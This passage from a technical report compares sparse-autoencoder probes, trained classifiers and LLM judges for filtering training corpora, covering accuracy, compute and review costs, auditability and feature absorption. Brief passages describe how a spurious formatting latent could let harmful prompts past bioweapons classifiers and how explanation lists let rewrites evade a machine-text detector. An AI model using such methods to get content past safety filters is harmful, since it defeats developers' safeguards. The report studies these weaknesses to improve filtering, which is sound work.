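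### Why a good discovery tool can be a poor filter

These results say little about how well an SAE detects a category that the developer has already chosen. A latent can reveal a difference between two datasets even if it is wrong about many individual documents. Suppose that it fires on a share $p$ of the documents with some property and a share $q$ of those without it. If the property occurs in a share $s_A$ of one dataset and $s_B$ of another, the latent's frequencies differ by

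$$(p-q)(s_A-s_B).$$

A mediocre latent might fire on 60% of documents with a property ($p=0.6$) and 10% of those without it ($q=0.1$). If the property occurs in 30% of one dataset and 10% of the other, the latent's frequency differs by 10 percentage points, which is easy to see in a few thousand documents. Used as a filter, the same latent would miss 40% of the documents with the property and flag 10% of the others.

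Jiang and colleagues' search experiments come closer to detection. They described a property in words, selected latents with matching descriptions, and ranked 10,000 texts by how active those latents were. For comparison, they had a language model expand the query and then ranked the texts using embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a text's meaning. A judge decided which texts matched, and they scored both rankings by average precision, which is 1 if all the matching texts come first.

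| Property, in texts from the Pile | Embeddings | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer format | 0.513 | 0.945 |
| Disclaimer or warning | 0.101 | 0.448 |
| Angry or hostile language | 0.462 | 0.176 |
| Sexually explicit language | 0.436 | 0.063 |

The table shows extremes, but overall the SAE matched or beat the embeddings on most collections. It did best on form and style, while two of its three largest losses in this corpus were on content that a developer might want to filter. Goodfire's removal of harmful features from this SAE may partly explain those losses. The SAE could still detect some sexual content, since its top latent for that query covered explicit narrative passages, but a latent for erotic stories would miss advertisements and insults.

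A larger reader model did not solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues used 100 random latents as classifiers and measured their agreement with the judge. After the descriptions were rewritten for each dataset, latents from a 70-billion-parameter reader agreed with the judge more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter reader on chatbot answers, which resemble the SAE's training text. The two were about equal on biology abstracts and the Pile.

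### How the three methods compare

The table brings together the available evidence on SAE probes, trained text classifiers and LLM judges for categories that a developer can define.

| | SAE probe | Trained text classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data needed | none if the latent descriptions are good enough; about 200 toxic examples per language for the Qwen filter | 100 to 1,000 examples to overtake Privacy Filter in Uppala's tests; 198,184 documents at EleutherAI | none to start; 30 to 100 to correct its strictness in Sunkavalli's tests |
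| Accuracy on familiar data | F1 above 0.90 on English toxicity | F1 of 0.94 on Chen and colleagues' synthetic documents | F1 of 0.96 on the same documents |
| Accuracy under shift | best of the probes on Rakuten's messages; worse than activation probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks | at least equal to the SAE probe on Rakuten's messages; Graehl's first taggers lost accuracy on new court judgments | large models about equal to the SAE probe at Rakuten; no benefit as a second step on Anthropic's corpus |
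| Adding a category | train another head or choose other latents, if the SAE has suitable ones | collect new labels and train again | write another definition |

Most of these figures come from different texts, so a higher number doesn't mean a better method. Only Anthropic's two F1 scores come from the same texts, and the method that scored higher on them did not stay ahead on real documents.

The judge's clearest advantage is in the row on adding a category, but that row covers only the first step. The developer still has to test the new definition against human labels and run the judge on every document again. An SAE probe can reuse latents if the developer has stored them, and a trained classifier can learn the new category from a judge's labels on a sample.

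Only Goodfire's work with Rakuten tested an SAE probe, a trained text classifier and an LLM judge on the same data. The SAE probe and the fine-tuned DeBERTa classifier both far outperformed the prompted 8-billion-parameter model. Dugan and colleagues also compared an SAE probe with a trained text classifier, on machine-written text.

*AxBench* also compared SAE latents with an LLM judge, and the judge did slightly better than the best single latent chosen using labels. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels from each source, and the judge's coarse labels produced a classifier almost as good as the one trained on SAE labels. The most common comparison has been between trained text classifiers and judges. Anthropic's test made this comparison, and so did Uppala and Graehl, who tested both on personal information and got mixed results.

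Neither the Qwen Team nor Gallifant and colleagues included a fine-tuned text classifier or an LLM judge in their tests on toxic text. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of an SAE probe with a trained text classifier on hazardous documents of the kind EleutherAI removed. EleutherAI has released its filtering code, data and models, so another group could train an SAE probe on the labelled documents used to train ModernBERT. To avoid the gap in the blocklist test, that group would also need people to label some web pages that the blocklist had let through.

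## What does each method cost on a large corpus?

A method that does well in tests may still be too expensive to run on a whole corpus, as Anthropic's LLM judge was. An SAE probe usually costs more to run than a small text classifier and much less than an LLM judge.

### Operations per token

A language model's forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Goodfire's reader model, Llama 3.1 8B, therefore needs about 16 billion operations per token.

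A probe needs fewer, because the reader model can stop at the layer that supplies the activations. About 1 billion of Llama's parameters belong to its vocabulary tables, and the other 7 billion are spread evenly over 32 layers. Running the first 12 layers takes

$$2\times\frac{12}{32}\times 6.98\times10^{9}\approx 5.2\times10^{9}$$

operations. The SAE encoder multiplies an activation of 4,096 numbers by a matrix with 32,768 rows, which adds

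$$2\times 4{,}096\times 32{,}768\approx 0.27\times10^{9}.$$

The total is about 5.5 billion operations, so the SAE step adds 5% to the compute an activation probe needs on the same layer. A logistic head adds a few thousand operations, which is negligible. The developer has to make the software stop at layer 12, since running all 32 layers would roughly triple the compute.

Goodfire also used overlapping chunks, which raises the figure by a third, to about 7.3 billion. Each chunk has 128 tokens but shares 32 with its neighbour, so it covers only 96 new ones.

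The choice of reader model affects compute far more than the SAE does. By the same calculation, Qwen3 1.7B, the smaller of the Qwen Team's two readers, takes about 1.5 billion operations when stopped halfway through its layers. Rathi and Radford's Gemma 2 9B takes 12.4 billion at layer 31, and the Llama 3.3 70B that Jiang and colleagues used takes 87 billion at layer 50.

ModernBERT-large, the text classifier in EleutherAI's filter, has 395 million parameters and takes about 0.8 billion operations per token, a seventh as many as Goodfire's set-up without overlap. A fastText model only looks up a stored vector for each word and word fragment and averages the vectors. That takes perhaps a thousand operations per token and can run on a CPU.

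### The cost of one trillion tokens

To turn operations into money, we need some assumptions:

- The GPU is an Nvidia H100 with a peak speed of 989.4 trillion operations per second, of which the job achieves 20%. Both figures come from the compute accounts in *It's All Training* (2026).
- An H100 costs $4.41 an hour, the rate in *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), which prices the annotation of legal opinions.
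- Documents average 1,000 tokens, so one trillion tokens is a billion documents.
- An LLM judge receives 200 tokens of instructions with each document, answers in 10 tokens, and gets no bulk discount.

For judges, the token counts and bills in *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) imply that Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4 and $20, and Claude Opus 5 costs $5 and $25. *Self-Driving Datasets* (2026), which extracts facts from scientific papers, gives prices of $0.13 and $0.38 for a hosted model that developers can also run themselves.

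The SAE probe would then need

$$\frac{5.5\times10^{9}\times10^{12}}{0.2\times 989.4\times10^{12}\times 3{,}600}\approx 7{,}700$$

GPU-hours. All the figures in this table are arithmetic from the same assumptions, not measurements:

| Method | Operations per token | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | about 1,000 | none | probably under $100 of processor time |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.8 billion | 1,100 | $4,900 |
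| Activation probe, Llama 3.1 8B to layer 12 | 5.2 billion | 7,300 | $32,000 |
| SAE probe, same layer | 5.5 billion | 7,700 | $34,000 |
| SAE probe with Goodfire's overlap | 7.3 billion | 10,300 | $45,000 |
| Judge, inexpensive hosted model | – | – | $160,000 |
| Judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | – | $1.25 million |
| Judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | $5.0 million |
| Judge, Claude Opus 5 | – | – | $6.25 million |

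The order of the methods is more reliable than the dollar figures. A job that used 40% of the GPU's peak speed would cost half as much. Hardware prices vary even more. *Self-Driving Datasets* prices the same 3,233 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs at $3,233 on internal machines and $12,448 on rented ones. The judge's cost also depends heavily on how much it writes. If Haiku gave 100 tokens of reasoning per document instead of a 10-token answer, its cost would rise from $1.25 million to $1.7 million.

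Whether $34,000 is a lot depends on the size of the model that the developer is training. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so labelling each token once with the SAE probe would add about 13% to the training compute for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 1.3% for one with 70 billion. For Rathi and Radford, labelling a token with Gemma would have taken 12.4 billion operations, more than the roughly 10.8 billion needed to train their largest model on it, which is probably why they labelled only a sample this way.

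A developer can also spread the compute used for annotation over several models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes a pretraining corpus that took about three days to annotate on eight H100s, and notes that the same annotations can be used for models of any size.

### Goodfire's comparison with judges

Goodfire found its probe about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, two judges with comparable accuracy on personal information. Goodfire's customer story gives the range as 15 to 500 times. Neither account explains why the lower figures differ or gives the prices and message lengths used to calculate the ratios.

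Savings of this size are plausible. In the worked example, with overlap included, the judges cost between 3.5 and 140 times as much as the SAE probe. The ratio depends on the judge's size and its provider's prices, so it will change when a provider changes its prices or releases a cheaper model that is accurate enough.

The saving comes from using a small reader model that doesn't have to write an answer. Goodfire points out that the saving applies equally to activation probes. It is therefore a reason to use probes in general, but not to add an SAE.

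Goodfire's cost comparison also leaves out trained text classifiers, presumably because it was meant for companies, which commonly use judges for this kind of work. Goodfire's much smaller DeBERTa model was at least as accurate as the SAE probe and should cost less to run. A developer who already planned to use a small classifier would pay more by switching to a probe.

Jiang and colleagues' saving of two to eight times was likewise measured against language models, and for comparing datasets instead of filtering them.

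### What developers have spent on real corpora

Most published accounts of labelling large corpora describe small classifiers or small language models. None of the runs in the following table used an SAE. Where a source gives only a document count, the figure in the last column is based on an assumed 1,000 tokens per document.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how its team selected educational pages for FineWeb-Edu. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) labels web pages by subject, page type and quality, and *propella-1* (2026) labels each document with 18 properties. In *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), Huang, Sun and colleagues sorted French medical web pages by topic.

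| Work | Classifier | Text labelled | GPU-hours | GPU-hours per trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | fine-tuned ModernCamemBERT, one label | 18.9 million documents | 5.9 (H100) | 310 |
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | linear regression on an embedding model, one label | 15 trillion tokens | 6,000 (H100) | 400 |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | language model with 0.5 billion parameters, 12 categories | 24 trillion tokens | 93,000 (calculated from its speed) | 3,900 |
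| EleutherAI | blocklist, then ModernBERT-large, one label | 550 billion tokens | 2,880 (H100) | 5,200 |
| *propella-1* | language model with 4 billion parameters, 18 properties | about 500 million documents | 13,800 (A100) | 28,000 |

The FineWeb-Edu figure provides a check on the arithmetic. Its embedding model has about 110 million parameters. For a model of that size, the worked example's assumptions give roughly 300 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, compared with the actual figure of 400.

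EleutherAI's filtering run took much more GPU time than its operation count suggests. EleutherAI estimates that building and applying the filter took $2.62\times10^{20}$ operations, or 0.83% of the compute for training the model. That would take about 370 GPU-hours at 20% of peak speed, but the filtering run used 80 H100s for a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. One possible reason is that the GPUs sat idle while CPUs searched for blocklisted terms. If training also ran at 20% of peak speed, filtering took about 6.5% as much GPU time as training, rather than 0.83%. The other figures in the worked example could be too low for similar reasons.

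The blocklist still saved a lot of computation, because 91.58% of the pretraining documents never reached ModernBERT. A developer could put a similar filter in front of an SAE probe. EleutherAI's operation count implies that the remaining 8.42% of documents contained about 17.5% of the tokens, perhaps because longer documents are more likely to contain two listed terms. An SAE probe that read only those documents would need about 1,350 GPU-hours per trillion tokens in the corpus instead of 7,700, but it would miss every hazardous document that the blocklist missed.

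*Essential-Web v1.0* reports that a prompted Qwen judge with 32 billion parameters labelled 1.4 documents per second on each GPU, while a fine-tuned model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled 70. The smaller model size made labelling only 3.6 times faster. Shortening the output from 791 tokens to 51 made it another 10 times faster, and leaving out the instructions gave a further factor of 1.4. Replacing written answers with a classifier head would have raised the speed to 189 documents per second. An SAE probe also avoids generating text, but so does any classifier with such a head.

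Large language models can label a whole corpus if the developer has enough hardware. *CodeGraph* (2026) reports that describing hundreds of millions of source-code files took about 400,000 A100 GPU-hours with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, which uses about 3 billion parameters per token.

Filtering costs also depend on the order of the steps. FineWeb-Edu keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. A hazard filter run before this selection would process more than 11 times as much text as one run after it.

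### Labelled examples and classifier training

A text classifier has to be trained on labelled examples, and labelling them can take more computation than running the classifier. By EleutherAI's accounting, writing and labelling examples with Llama models took about two-thirds of the operations, and running the ModernBERT classifier took less than a third.

The gap is even larger in Huang and colleagues' figures. Labelling examples for the topic classifier with two large Qwen models took 182.5 GPU-hours. The trained classifier then labelled all 21 million documents in 9.1 GPU-hours. Per document, the smaller Qwen model took about 250 times as long as the classifier. Training each classifier took 4 to 7 GPU-hours. Graehl reports a similar training time for an earlier version of his privacy tagger, about six hours by his extrapolation.

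An SAE probe that needs only a few hundred labelled examples could avoid most of this work. But 182.5 GPU-hours cost about $800 at the worked example's rate, while running the SAE probe over a trillion tokens costs $29,000 more than running ModernBERT. The saving on labels would matter mainly for a small corpus, or when experts have to provide the labels.

Token-level labels take more compute in either case. Huang and colleagues also trained a tagger to mark medical terms. It took 76.4 GPU-hours on the same 18.9 million documents that the topic classifier labelled in 5.9 GPU-hours, even though the tagger read only the middle 512 tokens of each.

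### Training and describing the latents

Training an SAE costs little compared with running it over a corpus. For each training token, the reader model takes 5.2 billion operations to produce the activation. The encoder and decoder together have 268 million weights, and training them takes about six operations per weight, or 1.6 billion per token. A billion training tokens would therefore take about 10 GPU-hours and cost $42, and ten billion would cost about $420. Karvonen and colleagues' nine-hour run on an A100 is consistent with the 10-hour estimate. Most of the expense is probably researchers' time and failed attempts.

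Developers can avoid even this cost by using a published SAE. Goodfire has released SAEs for two Llama models (Balsam, McGrath et al., 2025, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*).

Describing the latents is also cheap. Suppose the prompt for each latent contains 20 passages of 128 tokens plus some instructions, for a total of 3,000 tokens, and the language model writes a 30-token description. Describing 32,768 latents with Claude Haiku 4.5 would then cost about $100. A developer who trains a classifier head can train it first, then describe only the latents with non-zero weights.

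Finding examples of rare latents requires searching more text. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latent descriptions, draws its examples for one Llama SAE from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. A latent for something that occurs once in ten million tokens would probably not fire in that sample. Searching 100 million tokens would turn up about ten examples and take less than one GPU-hour.

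### Storing the latent activations

A developer who stores the latents can add a category later without running the reader model again. If 50 latents are active per token, and each takes two bytes for its index and two for its value, one token needs 200 bytes and a trillion tokens need 200 terabytes. Raw activations of 4,096 two-byte numbers take 8,192 bytes per token, or about 8,200 terabytes for the same trillion tokens.

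At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing the latents costs about $4,000 a month and storing the raw activations costs about $164,000. Storing the raw activations for a week costs more than recomputing them, while the latents can be stored for more than eight months before they cost more than another pass. Sparsity gives SAE probes this clear cost advantage over activation probes, whether or not the latents are interpretable.

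The storage advantage of sparse latents over raw activations mostly disappears for document-level labels. A max-pooled document has one value for every latent that fired on any of its tokens. If 2,000 different latents fired, their values take 8,000 bytes, about the same as one pooled raw activation. Either way, a billion documents would need only about 8 terabytes.

### Reviewing false positives

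If people check the flagged documents, their time can cost more than all the computation. The classifier from the earlier precision example has a false-positive rate of 1%. In a corpus of a billion documents, it would flag 10.9 million, and nearly 10 million of those would be harmless.

*LINEAGE* (2026) estimates that a person takes 20 to 60 seconds to classify a scientific paper by type and prices this work at $10 an hour. At that rate, reviewing 10.9 million documents would cost between $0.6 million and $1.8 million. Specialists who can recognise dangerous biology would charge far more.

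Halving the false-positive rate would save at least $280,000 in review, more than eight times the cost of running the SAE probe. A developer who plans to have people review every flagged document should therefore choose the most accurate classifier, even if it is several times more expensive to run. Having a language model judge the flagged documents and people check a sample would be cheaper. Claude Haiku 4.5 could read all 10.9 million for about $14,000.

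### When many categories share one pass

The reader model has to process a corpus only once, however many probes use its activations. Goodfire calls the extra inference compute for another probe negligible. Even a logistic regression on all 4,096 raw activation entries would add less than a minute of GPU time over a trillion tokens. Using a separate ModernBERT for each category would add 1,100 GPU-hours per category.

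With $K$ categories, the SAE probe therefore becomes cheaper than separate classifiers when

$$5.5 < 0.79\,K,$$

which is true from seven categories upward. With Goodfire's overlapping chunks, it takes ten. An activation probe has the same advantage and breaks even at the same number of categories without overlap.

But a developer doesn't need a separate classifier for each category. *Essential-Web v1.0* uses a single small model to assign labels in 12 categories, and *propella-1* covers 18 properties. If the developer knows all the categories in advance, probes may never save compute compared with a classifier like these. Sharing a reader model among probes makes more sense when categories are added at different times or maintained by different teams. The developer then has to store the activations or run the reader model again for each category added later.

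An SAE probe costs less if the developer is already running a language model over the corpus, for example to score how predictable each document is, because the activations then already exist. If a suitable SAE exists for one of that model's layers, the only extra computation is the encoder. For the SAE in the worked example, this would take about 380 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or $1,700, roughly a third of the cost of ModernBERT. An activation probe on the same layer would cost almost nothing.

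## Can a person check why a text was flagged?

Checking why a text was flagged can mean explaining one decision, finding a flaw in the classifier, or finding a flaw in the labelled data, and each needs a different kind of audit. Suppose a filter removes a harmless chemistry lecture from a training corpus. A reviewer may want to know what in the lecture triggered the flag. The developer may want to know whether the classifier also flags other harmless chemistry texts. If it does, the labelled examples may be at fault, perhaps because chemistry appeared only in the hazardous class.

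Dugan and colleagues argue that the main benefit of SAE probes is that people can interpret them, and that accuracy comes second. The other classifiers also allow some checks:

| Classifier | Explaining one decision | Finding a flaw in the classifier | Finding a flaw in the labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE probe | list the latents that raised or lowered the score | read the descriptions of the latents with the largest weights | compare how often each latent fires in each class |
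| Activation probe | highlight the tokens with the highest scores | run it on other text and read what scores highest | read the examples on which probe and label disagree |
| Trained text classifier | estimate how much each word mattered | read its errors and test altered texts | read the examples on which classifier and label disagree |
| LLM judge | read its stated reason | read the prompt and test it on known cases | read its reasons for disagreeing with a label |

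### Explaining one decision

With an SAE probe that has a logistic head, a reviewer can see exactly how much each latent contributed to the score, as in the invented directory example. An activation probe has no named latents to list, but a linear one can still score each token, so the reviewer can see which words raised the score most. Those words may be all the explanation a reviewer needs when the text contains a private address, because they are the address. They explain much less when a text is flagged as hazardous and the top-scoring words are ones such as "culture" and "growth".

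Trained text classifiers have the same limitation. LIME and SHAP, two widely used explanation methods, estimate how much each word contributed to a classifier's output. Dugan and colleagues object that these scores show which words mattered but not why.

An LLM judge can give its reason in plain sentences, so its explanation is the easiest to read. But the verdict may not depend on that reason. A reviewer can check that any passage the judge quotes is in the document, and the developer can delete that passage and run the judge again. If the verdict stays the same, the stated reason was probably incomplete or wrong.

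A reviewer can also read the judge's definition of the category in the prompt and check, for example, whether it excludes business addresses. But reading the definition does not show how the judge will apply it, since Bellibatlu and colleagues found that judges can change their answers when a prompt is reworded without changing its meaning.

### A latent for academic formatting

Bricken and colleagues give the clearest example of using an SAE to find a flaw, in their bioweapons classifiers. They read the training texts that activated the latents with the largest weights. One latent had a large negative weight, so its activation counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless. It fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics, which have no bearing on whether a question about pathogens is dangerous.

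They traced the problem to the synthetic data. The latent fired on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three synthetic sets, and a strong majority of its activity was on harmless prompts. The classifier had therefore learned a real pattern in its training data that would not hold elsewhere. The activation probe had learned the same pattern, but nobody could have seen this from its weights. Someone who knew about the flaw could have used it to get harmful prompts past both classifiers.

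Bricken and colleagues then removed the latent and retrained the classifier. Its performance fell on several of the synthetic test sets and stayed about the same on the human-written one. Those synthetic sets contained the same quirk, so a classifier could score better on them by relying on it. The drop therefore doesn't show that the latent was useful, and a developer who judged the repair by synthetic test scores alone would have wrongly restored it.

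Removing the latent fixes only the SAE probe. A developer could instead add harmful examples with academic formatting, which would weaken the link between that formatting and the harmless label for every classifier trained on the data. So an SAE can be useful for checking a dataset even if the developer then trains a different kind of classifier on it.

### Finding the same flaws without an SAE

Bricken and colleagues also looked for flaws using the raw activations. They took the activation entries with the largest weights in the probe and read the texts on which those entries were high, but found a much weaker flaw. This is a poor way to audit an activation probe, because a single entry rarely represents a concept. It makes more sense to examine the probe's whole weight vector.

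Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find a flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. One latent separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, even though it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. It could do so because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones more often ended in a space. They then ran an ordinary logistic regression on raw activations over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile. Its scores were also highest on punctuation, which pointed to the same flaw.

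They had a similar experience with the grammar dataset in which many labels seemed wrong. A latent led them to the suspicious labels, but they later found that they could also spot them by looking at where a logistic regression on raw activations disagreed with the labels. Some of the supposed errors may be sentences on which the three language models used to check the labels were stricter than people. In an earlier check, native English speakers had disagreed with only 13% of the labels, about half the share that the models marked as wrong.

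An SAE is still more convenient for this work, since websites such as Neuronpedia already provide descriptions and example texts for many latents. It also separates influences that an activation probe combines into one score. If a bioweapons probe responds mostly to pathogens and slightly to formatting, its highest-scoring texts will be about pathogens, and a reader may never notice that formatting also affects the score. In an SAE probe, formatting can have its own latent and weight.

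### Decision trees

A list of weights can still be too long to understand. The two-level tree that Bricken and colleagues drew avoids this by using only three latents. Its thresholds are all close to zero, so each condition amounts to whether a latent fired. Two answers fully explain any decision, such as "yes, it mentions a dangerous pathogen" and "yes, it describes how to aerosolise something".

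The trees they tested for accuracy were larger. They used validation data to choose a depth of five. A tree of that depth can contain up to 31 conditions, although any one text passes through at most five. Even these trees had a lower AUC than the logistic regressions. Trees built on latents did better than trees built on raw activations, as one would expect if single latents carry more meaning than single activation entries.

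Bricken and colleagues suggest using such a tree where understanding matters more than accuracy. For the tree to explain why a text was flagged, the developer would have to let it make the decisions. If a logistic regression labels the corpus and the tree only supplies explanations, a reviewer may be reading reasons for a decision that the tree would not have made.

### An auditable detector of machine-written text

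In work with Google DeepMind published in October 2026, Dugan and colleagues tried to make an SAE probe readable without losing much accuracy. Their task was to detect machine-written text, which is also a useful label for training data because a developer may want to limit how much of a corpus comes from other language models.

They trained their detectors on 610,000 English documents from a shared task at COLING, a computational linguistics conference. The full collection includes human writing and the output of 41 language models. They discarded every latent whose description predicted its activity with a rank correlation below 0.7. They then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty strong enough that only about 30 to 100 latents would contribute to a typical decision.

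They compared three ways of obtaining the latents. One used the published Gemma Scope SAEs on an unmodified Gemma 2 2B. Another also used the unmodified Gemma, but trained the SAEs further on text from the detection task. The third first fine-tuned Gemma as a detector and then trained the SAEs on that detector's activations. These are the F1 scores with the description filter in place, along with two baselines:

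| Detector | Familiar text (COLING development split) | COLING test split | RAID, a separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, no SAE | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Unmodified Gemma, published SAEs | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Unmodified Gemma, further-trained SAEs | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, SAEs trained on it | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |
| Logistic regression on features of writing style | 77.9 | 72.0 | 73.5 |

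The SAE probe with further-trained SAEs beat the fine-tuned detector by 17 points on the test split but lost to it by seven on familiar text. When the developers allowed each detector to flag 5% of human texts by mistake, the SAE probe caught 89% of the machine-written texts in the test split, compared with 53% for the fine-tuned detector. The SAE probe also did better than four existing detectors that had not been trained on this collection, the best of which reached an F1 of 86.7.

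This lead may come from using the unmodified Gemma rather than from the SAEs. When Dugan and colleagues put SAEs on the fine-tuned detector, it scored almost the same as the detector alone (75.4 against 75.2). The improvement appeared only when they used the unmodified Gemma. They suspect that Gemma learned to represent signs of machine-written text during pretraining, and that fine-tuning may have replaced these with cues that work only on the training text. If so, an activation probe on the unmodified model might do just as well, but their main comparison does not include one.

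The effect of keeping only well-described latents depended on the SAEs. With further-trained SAEs, the filter did not change F1 on the test split but lowered it by 1.6 points on familiar text. With the published SAEs, it lowered F1 on the test split from 88.9 to 80.9. A developer who filters the latents of a downloaded SAE may therefore see a much larger drop in F1 than in the best results. The test is also somewhat easier than it looks, because sources such as scientific papers and Wikipedia appear in both the training and the test collections.

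The audit found some cues that a developer might want to remove. The most predictive latents in the published SAEs included ones for HTML attributes and software licences, which indicate the source of a text more than its author. All the trained detectors were almost perfect on a separate collection of peer reviews from machine-learning conferences. Dugan and colleagues took this as a warning that the data contained shortcuts. One latent for double colons after bold headings fired on more than 54,000 reviews written by GPT-4o and only 11 written by people.

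Whether a developer should remove such a latent is a matter of judgement. If GPT-4o puts double colons in its headings wherever it is used, they are good evidence. But the next model may format its headings differently, and a detector that relied on the double colons would then get worse without any change in its score on the old test set. Dugan and colleagues leave the decision to whoever runs the detector, who can at least see that it relies on this latent.

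### Testing whether the explanation is right

With a logistic head, each latent's contribution to the score can be calculated exactly, but the description of what the latent represents can be wrong. Dugan and colleagues tested this by asking a language model to rewrite documents, removing only what one latent's description refers to. If the description is right, the score should change by about as much as that latent had contributed.

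The test used 1,000 documents from each collection, half of them human-written. For the filtered probe with further-trained SAEs, the rank correlation between expected and actual changes in score was 0.80 on peer reviews and 0.54 on the more varied COLING texts. Removing what a latent was described as detecting moved the score in the expected direction for 92% of latents on the reviews and 81% on COLING.

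Some of this disagreement comes from the test. Many common latents activate on punctuation or the ends of sentences, which a rewrite can hardly remove while keeping the meaning. On COLING, the rewrites changed the intended latent by only about 37% of its usual strength and the other active latents by an average of 14%. The peer-review results are therefore a better guide to whether the descriptions are right, although that dataset has unusually simple cues.

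Better descriptions gave more accurate predictions. In one of the peer-review tests, the correlation between expected and actual changes was 0.78 for the quarter of latents with the lowest description scores and 0.87 for the quarter with the highest, even though all these latents had passed the filter.

Dugan and colleagues also tested whether the most important latents together account for the decision. They gave a language model the ten largest contributions in each direction and asked it to rewrite machine-written documents so that the detector would classify them as human. Rewrites based on these lists changed far more decisions than rewrites based on a general request to make the text sound human. This suggests that the lists contained much of what the detectors relied on. An explanation detailed enough for an auditor can therefore also help someone evade the filter.

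The one clear exception was the unmodified Gemma with further-trained SAEs, where the lists changed only 3.4% of decisions on peer reviews after one rewrite and about 22% after three. Dugan and colleagues attribute this to evidence spread over so many latents that no list of ten could capture it. On COLING, the same kind of probe had 136 latents with non-zero weights, and about 101 of them contributed to a typical document. A reviewer who reads only the top ten sees the largest contributions, but the other 91 or so may add up to more.

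### How reliable the descriptions are

A description can score highly and still be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on the name "Tom" only after the word "Hello". If every "Tom" in the sample follows "Hello", a language model will describe the latent as firing on "Tom", and that description will get a perfect score. In an informal check, they had language models turn some descriptions into search patterns, then compared the matches with the latents' activations. About half of the descriptions were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

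Such an error is hard to notice when reading an explanation. If the text contains "Tom" and the latent fires, the description looks correct. The error shows up only in texts where the same name appears but the latent doesn't fire. An auditor should therefore also look at texts that fit the description but did not activate the latent.

*SAEVerbalizer* checked 200 latents by hand and found much worse results for published descriptions, with only 23 latents having both a coherent pattern and an accurate description. For a random sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be between about 8% and 17%. Better descriptions could help with only the 22 latents that had a coherent pattern but a wrong description.

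By contrast, about half of the published latents that Dugan and colleagues used passed their filter, as did about two-thirds of the further-trained ones. The two results come from SAEs of very different sizes and use different standards. A vague description can predict roughly which documents activate a latent without satisfying a person who reads the examples. In the hand-checked SAE, the more reliable descriptions seemed to cluster among the latents with low index numbers, probably because its training procedure gives those latents the broadest role in reconstruction.

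A latent can also be useful for a task that its description does not mention. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The latent appears to be fine and the description wrong. Another latent, for strings of numbers, identified headlines from Barack Obama's presidency with an AUC of 0.782, which looks more like a quirk of the dataset. An auditor who read only the descriptions would probably suspect both latents, and would have to read the texts that activate them to tell the two cases apart.

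### Splitting and absorption

Even accurate descriptions can mislead if the SAE divides concepts in unexpected ways. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letters of words, which are easy to check. In one Gemma Scope SAE, they found one latent for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for words that begin with a capital "L". This is called feature splitting, and it does little harm to an audit as long as the reader recognises that the two latents belong together.

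Absorption is harder to notice. In another of these SAEs, one latent fired on most words that begin with "s" and detected them with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although the model could identify its first letter. Instead, a latent for the word "short" fired, and its direction included a "starts with S" component. That component was about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied about as much first-letter information as the main latent would have.

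Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by setting latents to zero and measuring how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction and repeated the test, so on this word the narrow latent was supplying the first-letter information that the general latent would normally supply.

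The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE learns to do this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have directions $a$ and $b$, both of length 1 and at right angles, and that the activation for "short" contains $a+b$. An SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

| Latents active on "short" | Decoder directions | Rebuilt activation | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| general and narrow | $a$ and $b$ | $a+b$ | $2\lambda$ |
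| narrow only | $a+b$ | $a+b$ | $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$ |

Both options rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. In an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents, the second also leaves room for another latent. It has this advantage whenever one concept always comes with another, as "short" always comes with "starts with S". In a small simulation with four artificial concepts, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general concept stopped firing in exactly the cases where both occurred.

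They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the number of latents or the sparsity did not get rid of it. First-letter latents tended to have high precision but low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and low precision but high recall in SAEs with many. None of the SAEs' first-letter latents performed as well as a linear probe on the raw activations.

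Many concepts that matter for data filtering have this structure. Every mention of anthrax is a mention of a dangerous pathogen, so an SAE could have a latent for dangerous pathogens that fires on plague and smallpox but not on anthrax. A rule based on the general latent would miss anthrax, and the latent's description would not reveal this. A trained head could give weight to the anthrax latent, but only if the labelled examples included anthrax. Chanin and colleagues tested real language models only on first letters, so their work does not show how often this happens with pathogens.

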